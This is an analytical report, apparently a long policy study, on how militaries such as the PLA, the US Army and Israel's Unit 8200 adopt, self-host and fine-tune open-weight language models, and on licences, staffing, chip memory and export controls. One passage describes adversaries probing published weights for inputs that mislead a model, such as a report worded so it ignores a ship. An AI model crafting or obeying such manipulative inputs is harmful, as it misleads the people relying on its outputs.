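The first figure provides almost no information about DeepSeek, because the period ended before R1 came out. Haver's figure overstates the number of purchases, since it can include the same document several times. Reuters saw the Jamestown Foundation's findings before Cheung and Lau published them that week, but could not verify all the tenders behind them. The House committees' report is harder to compare, because the five notices IANS describes are examples, not a total.

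Probasco and colleagues write that the notices in their dataset are no longer available online, so a recount can't easily settle the matter. The dataset also never included classified purchases, so it probably under-represents the most sensitive uses. Most of the AI purchases in it were small, and many had to be finished within three to six months, which looks more like experimenting than equipping forces at scale.

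Notices naming DeepSeek are also rare. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. A hundred DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000. But the PLA also has to buy food, spare parts and building work, so the small share doesn't mean that it considers the model unimportant.

The counts consistently show that DeepSeek was the favourite in 2025. Reuters saw only one tender that named Qwen, and Haver found far more references to DeepSeek than to Qwen or ChatGLM. By 2026, some buyers were asking for several model families at once. The House committees' examples are too few to show how common this was, but they show that some units did not want to rely on one developer.

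Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three projects that were likely for intelligence work and fifteen more that might have been. One of the three, from a shipbuilding research institute, required an "OpenAI interface", which Haver takes as a sign that the institute wanted OpenAI's technology. The phrase may equally have meant the format software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models, which many Chinese models also accept.

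### The two cyber-range notices

McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA request for a cyber range, a closed network on which staff practise attacking and defending computers. The House committees also describe such a request. Both accounts name DeepSeek and quote the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The requests appear to be for the same project, but they are separate notices, because McFaul and Bresnick's dates from March 2025 and the committees' from 10 July.

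IANS does not give the year of the July notice. If it was 2025, the notice could easily be a second attempt at the same purchase, since Chinese buyers often have to advertise again when too few companies bid. But IANS was writing in November 2026, and when a news report leaves out the year, it usually means the current one. A notice from July 2026 would more likely be for a later phase, or from another unit that had copied the wording. McFaul and Bresnick place their buyer in Anhui Province, so knowing where the committees' buyer is would help settle the question. Without that information, the two notices are evidence of at least one project and perhaps two.

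Either way, the PLA was shopping for a training facility. The committees did not identify any live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

### Why the PLA chose Chinese models

Chinese-language ability is an obvious reason for the move, at least away from the first Llama models. Their vocabulary included fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, so many common characters had to be split into several pieces, and Chinese text took more time and computing power to process. The models were also trained mostly on English text. Extra training could fix some of these problems, but models from DeepSeek and Alibaba did not need it.

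According to Cheung and Lau, PLA authors put more weight on hardware. They say DeepSeek needs so little computing power that it can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which are less advanced than the best American ones. In principle, any model can run on any sufficiently large chip once someone adapts the software. Huawei was already offering DeepSeek's models on its own chips in February 2025, so a PLA unit could buy the two together. The PLA also continued to request Nvidia chips that year.

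Some of the technical claims behind this enthusiasm are doubtful. One paper that Cheung and Lau cite puts DeepSeek at about an eighth of the size of GPT-4 and concludes that DeepSeek could run on drones. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. The full version of R1 takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so only the much smaller distilled models could run on a drone.

Another reason is control, which officials call "algorithmic sovereignty". The term means relying less on Western technology and having more say over important digital systems. McFaul and Bresnick report that many of the notices they studied require domestic technology, so buyers bound by that requirement may never have compared Qwen with Llama.

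The need for secrecy explains why the PLA wants to hold a model's weights, but not why it wants Chinese models. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), the PLA unit that used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information. That is a good reason not to send secrets to an outside server, but on an isolated network a copy of Llama is as private as a copy of Qwen.

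Fear of what foreign developers may have put into the weights gives the Chinese military a reason to prefer Chinese models. An army cannot rule out hidden behaviour by testing, and it has more reason to suspect an opponent's companies than its own. Chinese security researchers also worry about ideology. Haver cites a 2024 article from the People's Public Security University, a police institution, which warned that ChatGPT might carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

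Domestic models have biases of their own. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* notes that Chinese models have refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or repeated the state's position. Military analysts often need to ask about Taiwan. The military could train away refusals, but its analysts might not notice a slanted answer that agreed with what they had always heard. Haver warns that such models could make PLA intelligence less objective.

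### The PLA's own doubts

Some PLA authors are wary of DeepSeek even though it is Chinese. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy who thought R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles. The experts preferred V3 for such work but found that it reasoned less well and sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, including overly aggressive target assignments. Cheung and Lau call V3 "more compact", but DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, so both have 671 billion weights. The experts may have meant one of the smaller distilled versions.

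Defence research institutes also complained that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the tests were too small. If a model assigns targets dangerously in 5% of cases, a trial of 20 cases has a 36% chance of showing no such mistake, and a team could easily conclude that the model was safe. With 100 cases, the chance falls to 0.6%. Few armies could stage a hundred realistic engagements with real equipment, and a simulation tests the model only in situations that the simulation's programmers thought of.

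Other authors worry that the openness that made the model easy to get could also lead to exposed code, data leaks and manipulation by an adversary. Manipulation is a real drawback of published weights. The US military can download the same DeepSeek model, run it millions of times and look for inputs that mislead it, such as a report worded so that the model ignores a ship. PLA fine-tuning would change the model, but some of the tricks would probably still work. With a closed model, an adversary would first have to steal the weights or get access to the service.

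Researchers had voiced more general doubts before DeepSeek became popular. According to Haver, AMS researchers wrote in 2023 that there was too little suitable text for training intelligence models and that state secrets were difficult to use as training data. Others at the same centre warned in 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control. Switching to DeepSeek did not solve these problems, because they do not depend on a model's country of origin.

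The PLA's official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has published more articles stating that a human commander has the final say over AI. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while coverage of AI as a whole grew 2.6-fold. Lim counted keywords and phrases in a newspaper that prints only what the military leadership authorises, so the figures reflect the official position and not what officers do.

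Probasco and colleagues write, however, that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Officers who lack the experience to plan an operation may also be unable to spot flaws in an AI-generated plan.

### Whether a Chinese developer could refuse

Chinese developers have banned military use in their licences. Zhipu's 2023 licence for ChatGLM-6B, an early member of the family that NORINCO's engineers chose, prohibited it, as did DeepSeek's licence for V3 at its release in December 2024. These bans resembled the one in Meta's terms for Llama, and there is no sign that either company enforced them against the PLA or an arms maker. NORINCO's academy may have had separate permission from Zhipu, or it may have ignored the licence.

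DeepSeek soon dropped the ban for its main models. It published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows any use, and an updated V3 under the same licence in March. A PLA unit that installed R1 in February 2025 broke no terms, but one that installed the original V3 did, unless DeepSeek had agreed to it. Commercial reasons could explain the change, although it came just as PLA interest was growing. Programmers know the MIT licence well, so a company that wants many users has good reason to choose it. Zhipu later moved its GLM models to the MIT licence too.

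Chinese developers have since tightened their commercial terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer with such a licence can still refuse a company that earns a lot of money from its model, but it has no similar power over an army, which earns nothing from the model.

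If a developer wanted to refuse the PLA, the Chinese government would have many ways to pressure it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency. There is no public sign that officials have used either law against an AI developer, and they may not need to. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading developers run at heavy losses and get support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. The two Republican chairmen, who were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, write that these companies increasingly "answer to Beijing". Financial dependence does not prove that anyone gave an order, but a company that relies on state support would risk a great deal by refusing.

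Public statements reveal little about whether any Chinese developer has refused to work with the military. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about military use, according to The Jerusalem Post. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but the published remarks included no evidence. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025 for aiding China's military modernisation, the company said the decision had no factual basis. That denial suggests Zhipu did not want foreigners to see it as a military supplier, but it does not amount to a refusal to supply the military. A developer that had turned the PLA away would have good reason to keep quiet about it in China, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there were none.

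The House committees also found, according to IANS, that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. US intelligence agencies normally use that phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated for higher confidence. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. They could have been buying a model, watching a demonstration or inspecting the company's security, and Zhipu might have refused whatever they asked for.

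Seyfferth (2026), writing for the German website Dr. Web about a Bloomberg investigation, adds that four of Zhipu's founders had worked on a project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. These findings do not show that Zhipu agreed to do anything for the PLA, or that it could not have declined.

The PLA may not need the developers' cooperation. Private contractors won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found, although CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that state-owned firms still lead military AI procurement overall. A contractor can download R1, install it on Huawei servers and hand over the system without contacting DeepSeek. DeepSeek would be no more able to stop this than Meta was with ChatBIT, and it would have to oppose its own country's military to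 try.

A reluctant Chinese developer could still withhold a few things, such as its engineers' time, custom training and unpublished models. The PLA would need the developer to cooperate, or higher authorities to order it to. The PLA could also go to a competitor, and the buyer who consulted suppliers in May already wanted models from four companies.

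## How much expertise self-hosting takes

One engineer can get an open-weight model working for a few colleagues in a day. Connecting a model to an army's sensors and command systems takes several companies, and training a new one takes specialists whom most governments don't employ. No developer can stop a state from using its copy of the weights, but the people needed for this work might refuse to do it.

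The table lists the tasks in rough order of difficulty. Few organisations publish how many people they assign to this work, so the staffing figures are estimates from a handful of documented projects.

| Step | Skills it takes | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a model to a few users | Ordinary system administration | 1 |
| Connecting it to documents | Programming, search and control over who can read what | 1 to 3 |
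| Fine-tuning it | Preparing data and running training | 2 to 20 |
| Testing it for the task | Statistics and long experience of the task | 3 to 10 |
| Serving thousands of users on a closed network | Systems engineering and security | About 10 |
| Joining it to sensors and command systems | Integrating military software and equipment | Dozens, usually in several companies |
| Training a model from scratch | Large-scale training and data engineering | About 15 for a small model, hundreds for a leading one |

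### Running a model and connecting it to documents

Free programs such as vLLM and Ollama load a model's weights, accept questions and return answers. Picking a model that fits the available memory, setting it up and restarting it when it fails is routine work for a system administrator. In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the US Army's Research and Analysis Center (TRAC) ran T0, a published model with three billion weights, on classified networks during an Army experiment. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports that T0 summarised documents and sorted them by topic but performed poorly on Army jargon.

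A downloaded model also wasn't trained on an agency's own files. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which search software adds relevant passages from the files to the prompt. A competent programmer can build a basic version from free components in about a week. Controlling access to the files takes more care. If a captain isn't allowed to read a personnel file, the search has to skip that file when the captain uses the system, because the model may repeat anything in its prompt.

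An agency can also buy software for this step. EdgeRunner AI, an American defence contractor, sells a program that runs on a laptop, answers questions about a soldier's documents and links to the passages it used (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., *EdgeRunner 20B*, 2025).

### Fine-tuning and testing

TRAC later fine-tuned models on Army text, and Ruiz and Sell alone wrote the paper about this work. They downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens, and produced three models in succession.

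For the first model, they barely cleaned the text. For the second, they removed tables of contents and other filler, switched to Llama 2 and added 52,000 general questions and answers, but the model struggled with follow-up questions. For the third, they had a larger open-weight model turn the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, mixed in 300,000 general ones and trained Mistral 7B on the result. Training took 26 hours on four data-centre chips, or about 72 hours including the time to generate the questions. The project took them more than a year. They collected the publications in March 2023 and again in April 2024, and presumably spent much of the time in between finding out why each model fell short.

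Llama 2's terms banned military use, and TRAC's paper came out in October 2024, shortly before Meta made its exception for US national security. Unless TRAC had separate permission, it ignored the same kind of ban as the six researchers who wrote the ChatBIT paper.

FitzGerald and 19 colleagues at the company EdgeRunner fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million military questions and answers. They did more than 40 full training runs to find good settings. They found, for example, that small batches of examples harmed the model's reasoning, and that adding machine-written reasoning steps to the training data made the results worse every time. An engineer who already knows such things can save a newcomer weeks, but the newcomer can also read about them because EdgeRunner has published its findings.

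Testing a model takes people who know the job it will do. Three Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience checked over 5,600 of EdgeRunner's test questions, and a former Army cyber expert wrote another 142. Most armies have people like this and don't need an AI developer to provide them.

Someone also has to interpret the results. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that their model matches GPT-5 on military tasks, with a few exceptions. But on the cyber questions at medium reasoning effort, it made 39% more errors than GPT-5. They count this as a tie because the test, with 142 questions, is too small to rule out chance. If GPT-5 got 14 wrong, 39% more errors would mean only five or six more. On combat medicine at high effort, their model made about 69% more errors than GPT-5, too large a difference to be explained by chance. On 5,000 general military questions, it made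 about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium and high effort. EdgeRunner keeps the actual scores secret, so a buyer can't tell from the paper whether either model is good enough for a medic to rely on.

### CamoGPT and NIPRGPT

Serving thousands of people is harder than serving a few, partly because every conversation takes up memory. While a model writes an answer, the software stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them. For Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, these take about 0.33 megabytes per token. A hundred simultaneous conversations of 4,000 tokens each therefore need about 131 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 140 gigabytes needed for the weights. Engineers also have to spread the load over many chips, queue requests and keep the service running when a machine fails. On a government network, they must also get security approval and set up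 user accounts and logs.

CamoGPT, a chatbot for the US Army, ran on this model for a time. Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, describes a team of eight (three service members and five contractors). CamoGPT had 75,000 users by August 2025 and worked on both an unclassified military network and a classified one. The team hosted models published by companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own. An official quoted in *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials* called the underlying model "expendable", since the team could swap it for a better one. More than eight people were probably involved, because the Army already had other staff running its networks and data centres.

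The Air Force's NIPRGPT had more users but was less clearly built in-house. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* traces it to a software platform that the laboratory developed in Rome, New York. But an Air Force spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* described it as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated in coordination with the laboratory. More than 700,000 people across the military used it during its development and trial. The size of its staff is not public.

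Neither tool lasted long as a general service. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a site meant to give its whole workforce commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. The Air Force had planned to keep NIPRGPT running into 2026, but after the launch it decided to close the tool on 31 December, when its contract ended. Users had three weeks to move their work, without an export tool.

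The Army kept CamoGPT but moved it back to research and development, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). For everyday use, soldiers have GenAI.mil and a service from the contractor Ask Sage. Ask Sage's contract is worth up to $49 million over five years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. In August 2026, EdgeRunner and the Army centre behind CamoGPT announced an open-weight model fine-tuned partly on CamoGPT's data. The company's announcement, carried by Intelligence Community News as *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, reports up to 37% fewer errors on six tests the two partners created themselves.

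A small team could therefore host open-weight models for a large workforce, yet the Pentagon still steered its staff towards commercial services. No evidence suggests that anyone had refused to maintain either tool. A state that can host its own models may still prefer company-hosted ones because they are better or more convenient, and those companies then regain run-time leverage.

### Joining a model to command systems

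A radar, a drone and a supply database may each record places and times in a different format. Before a language model can use them together, engineers have to convert the data, connect the equipment and make sure the system still works when a radio link fails. Most of this work has little to do with the model, so having the weights barely helps.

In June 2026 the US Army put Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, in charge of the common data layer for its new command system. U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) lists Palantir and Raft as partners and says the decision followed trials with two infantry divisions. Army researchers have spent more than four years on COA-GPT, a planning tool, according to U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The company Hyssos Tech helped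 with the interface, which lets commanders direct the tool by drawing on a shared map.

Computing power is also a problem near the front. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* said that storage and computing barely limited AI at headquarters, but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". The Army is designing the command system so that it can add new models quickly, which would make a model much easier to replace than the contractors who connect it to everything else.

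### Unit 8200's model

Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance unit, built its own language model from intercepted Arabic conversations. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* and The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) revealed this in March 2025, after a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Israeli army set up a team to explore military uses. The unit had first asked OpenAI for direct access to its model and permission to integrate it into an internal, offline system. According to +972 Magazine, OpenAI refused both requests. The article gives no reason. The army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so it could still use them, though without an offline copy.

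Even OpenAI's consent would not have been enough. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, said in a 2024 lecture that existing models could process formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. Transcripts of everyday conversations are scarce online, but the unit had millions of conversations from its surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. One source put the training data at 100 billion words.

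By the usual rule of thumb for English, that is about 133 billion tokens. This is more than 1,600 times as much text as TRAC used, but about an eighth of what Meta used for the first 13-billion-weight Llama. It would be enough to train a small model or to retrain an existing one extensively. +972 Magazine does not report whether the unit started from published weights.

Reservists brought expertise that Unit 8200 lacked. The project had made little progress before October 2023, when the army called up reservists for the war in Gaza. The unit then sought out Israelis who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of its employees took part during their reserve duty. A security source said the recruits had knowledge previously available only to "a very exclusive group of companies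 worldwide".

Nobody has published how many people worked on the model. For comparison, Meta's paper on the first LLaMA lists 14 authors and its paper on Llama 2 lists 68. Neither list is likely to include everyone who kept the computers running.

The reservists' employers apparently had little say in their reserve duty. Google said its employees' service was not connected to the company. Although OpenAI could keep its model off the unit's network, the army could still call up people who knew how to build another. Few states could copy this approach, because it requires both compulsory service and a domestic AI industry that employs people with those skills.

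The large model's results are unknown. It was still in training in late 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed it. Unit 8200 was already using smaller models to transcribe and translate calls and to find people who expressed anger at the occupation. Intelligence sources said that these models, together with mass surveillance, had led to significantly more arrests.

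Microsoft restricted the unit's use of its services after further reports about surveillance, a dispute that Lawfare discusses. Microsoft could do this because the unit was using its cloud.

### Private integrators in China

The Chinese military buys much of this work from contractors. One of the largest DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found went to 100 Trust, a private company in the coal-mining province of Shanxi that is eligible for classified projects. The company builds its computing systems mainly around Huawei's processors and AI chips. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, are all for AI hardware, so the military seems to have chosen it more for machines than for scarce AI researchers.

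A buyer whose contractor withdrew would have plenty of others to ask. CSET examined 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organisations that won at least two. Close to three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership, and most of those companies were founded after 2010. In total, 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts, and 2,229 of them won nothing. Where the notices gave a price, the average contract was worth about $256,000, so many were within reach of a small company.

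These figures cover every kind of AI and end before DeepSeek released R1, so they only indirectly indicate how many companies can install and adapt a language model. Established suppliers also remained important. State-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties made up 11 of the 15 biggest contract winners, and 25 organisations won 23% of all contracts.

### Whether AI agents can replace the staff

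AI agents can do some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its own researchers use coding agents. From August to mid-October 2026, the agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate on jobs that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the models may not have improved that much.

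Suppose a job takes an engineer three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 25% of the time and the engineer redoes each failed job from scratch, the engineer spends an average of 0.5 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.75 hours per job, a saving of 8%. At a success rate of 79%, the average is 0.5 + 0.21 × 3 = 1.13 hours, a saving of 62%. A state could manage with fewer engineers in the second case, but it would still need someone who can recognise a bad result.

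The 25% figure probably makes self-hosting look harder than it is. OpenAI's engineers write software for new models and one of the world's busiest services, while a ministry can install vLLM, which others have already written and tested. Agents can also do better within a system that experts have designed for them. On 19 November 2026, OpenAI described one such system, in which agents find and fix faults that slow ChatGPT down.

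However, OpenAI's researchers are experts with some of the best agents available. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. A refused state might have to use an open-weight model that is several months behind, on a closed network where the agent can't look anything up online. It might also have nobody who can judge the agent's work, and agents would help least where engineers are scarcest.

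A closed developer can refuse to let a state use its coding agent, but the state can run an open-weight one instead.

### Who could still refuse

Staff who refused to do the easier steps would cause little more than a delay. If one of CamoGPT's engineers had quit over a new use, the Army would have lost an eighth of the team and perhaps some undocumented knowledge, but many other programmers can host a published model. Service members can't turn down lawful work because they dislike it. Contractors can, but some were set up specifically to do military work. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes EdgeRunner as a veteran-founded company whose agents learn from former operators and real military tasks. Such a company is unlikely to object to military use in general, though it might object to a particular order.

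The companies that connect models to command systems are harder to replace. If Anduril or Palantir withdrew, the US Army might need a long time to rebuild the data connections. Either company probably has more leverage over the Army than the developer of an open-weight model. But both depend heavily on government customers, so refusing would cost them a lot.

People who can train a large model from scratch are the hardest to find. A few dozen of them could perhaps have delayed Unit 8200's project if the army had lacked the power to call them up. Where there is no conscription, they can decline the job, but a state that can download a model good enough for its purpose doesn't need to ask them.

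## Chips and export controls as a limit on self-hosting

A state that has a model file and staff who can run it also needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. The smallest useful models run on a laptop, while the largest need more than two servers of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the suitable chips. The US government decides which countries may buy them, so it may still be able to block a state that the model's developer can no longer refuse.

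### How many chips hold a model

The memory a model's weights take up is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The table shows this figure for four models, along with the number of 80-gigabyte chips, such as Nvidia's H100, needed to hold the weights.

| Model | Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First LLaMA, 13B | 13 billion | 2 | 26 GB | 1 |
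| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Engineers can save memory by rounding the weights so that each takes fewer bytes, though this usually loses some accuracy. GLM-5.2 needs 19 H100s at two bytes per weight but five at half a byte. Newer chips also have more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a standard server of eight can hold DeepSeek-R1, which is slightly too big for eight H100s.

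DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so the whole model has to stay in memory. It takes up nearly five times as much memory as Llama 3.3 70B but does about half as much arithmetic per token.

### Users and long-running agents

Adding the working memory that each conversation takes up gives a total of roughly

*P* × *b* + *n* × *t* × *k*

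where *P* is the number of weights, *b* the bytes per weight, *n* the number of conversations going on at once, *t* the tokens in each and *k* the working memory per token. For Llama 3.3 70B, *k* is about 0.33 megabytes. DeepSeek designed its model to compress these intermediate results, so for R1 *k* is only about 0.07 megabytes.

An AI agent that works for hours builds up a long record of the files it has read and the commands it has run. The next table shows how many 80-gigabyte chips are needed if each chat has 4,000 tokens and each agent's record has 100,000.

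| Work going on at once | Chips for Llama 3.3 70B | Chips for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chat | 2 | 9 |
| 100 chats | 4 | 9 |
| 100 agents | 43 | 18 |
| 1,000 agents | 412 | 97 |

These are minimums, because a large service usually keeps several copies of the weights and needs extra chips to answer quickly. The larger model needs fewer chips than the smaller one to run many agents, so the choice of model matters for a state short of chips.

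It could also delay the work. An agency that can run 100 agents at once can get through 1,000 jobs in ten batches. The delay would hardly matter for a backlog of old case files, but it could matter a great deal to a team trying to fix flaws in its software before an attacker finds them.

### Running, fine-tuning and training

Inference takes about two arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses. Training takes about six, because the program also has to work out how each weight should change. Training also needs more memory. Ordinary fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a 70-billion-weight model needs 1,120 gigabytes, or 14 H100s. Fine-tuning with LoRA can take only two to four H100s.

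Fine-tuning is still quick because the training set is small. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed could fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens in about two hours.

Training a leading model from scratch takes much more computing than running one. DeepSeek reported that training V3 used 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. This took about two months on 2,048 chips and would have taken 20 years on sixteen. A chip shortage therefore limits a state's ability to train its next model far more than its ability to run the one it already has.

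Inference is also easier than training to move to weaker chips. Each server can answer its own users without waiting for the others, so a state can make up for slow chips by buying more of them. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step, and one faulty chip can delay all the others.

### What the PLA asked for

The PLA laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 wanted them for "electromagnetic-characterization" and "infrared-characterization" modelling, according to McFaul and Bresnick, which presumably means predicting how objects look to radar and heat sensors. It planned to use two models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. At two bytes per weight, both would fit on three H100s. Sixteen would be enough to fine-tune the larger model in full, which may have been the plan, but the laboratory may also have chosen that number because two standard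 servers hold sixteen chips.

DeepSeek-70B is probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek distilled into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. If so, half a year after Meta objected to ChatBIT, a Chinese military laboratory was asking for American chips to run a model built on an American one. Meta could not stop the laboratory from running the model, but the US government had a rule against selling it the chips.

Two months later, another buyer wanted a server with Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip made for China, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". Others tried to rent computing power. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. This was mainly a request for conventional computing, since 10 million core-hours is a year's work for about 1,140 processor cores, or perhaps ten to twenty ordinary servers.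 The supplier could have been a Chinese company that had bought A100s legally before the US restricted them in late 2022.

McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. The requests show that some military engineers preferred Nvidia's chips even after Chinese alternatives were on sale, but not whether the PLA received the hardware.

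Other buyers required domestic technology, and the contractor 100 Trust built its systems around Huawei's Ascend chips. The Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory, so a buyer needs eleven to hold DeepSeek-R1, compared with nine H100s. Two extra chips matter little to an army with a large budget. Moving training to Huawei's chips has been harder. DeepSeek reportedly failed in 2025 to train a new model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's, keeping Huawei's for inference. McFaul and Bresnick note reports that Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, now trains on Huawei's chips, so training on them may be getting easier.

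### Whether the PLA needs Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that restricting chip sales does little to hold back China's armed forces. McFaul and Bresnick quote him as saying that the People's Liberation Army "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China doesn't need Nvidia's chips to build its military.

The security concern has some basis. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and the company denied building any. But the PLA buyer requested a server full of H20s that same month. Some units evidently worry less than the regulator does, or worry less about a machine that stays offline.

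McFaul and Bresnick answer that the PLA keeps asking for American chips. These requests refute the claim that the PLA won't use the chips, but it might still manage without them, since an engineer may ask for an H100 because it is faster and the software is familiar. Their argument about models trained on American-designed chips is stronger, because it holds even if the PLA never buys a chip. On this view, controls slow down the companies that train the models, so the military gets worse models and gets them later. CSET also concludes that relaxing export controls would help China develop and use military AI. But controls come too late for models that are already public, such as DeepSeek V3.

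Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, and Huang now sounds less sure that China is not using American chips to train its weapons. He did not repeat his earlier assurance on this point when House lawmakers questioned him in December 2026, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

### The H200 sales to China

In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way for Nvidia to sell H200s to China, and in January 2026 it began reviewing applications case by case. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the change followed months of lobbying by Huang. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

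In July, the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, the first deliveries had reached ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

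By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the government would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The government did not want Chinese companies to rely more heavily on American technology. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

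Even so, Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H800, so 10,000 of them could in principle repeat the training of DeepSeek V3 in under two weeks. This gives some support to McFaul and Bresnick's argument about training, since the PLA could then use whatever those companies publish.

Small purchases were possible too. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a university's October purchasing result, which listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $60,000. At that price, the PLA's average AI contract of 2023 and 2024 would buy about four, enough to run a 70-billion-weight model for a good number of people. EconoTimes also mentions that an eight-chip server in mainland China was quoted at about three times the previous year's price, which suggests that buyers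 could find the chips but paid heavily for them.

### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied it.

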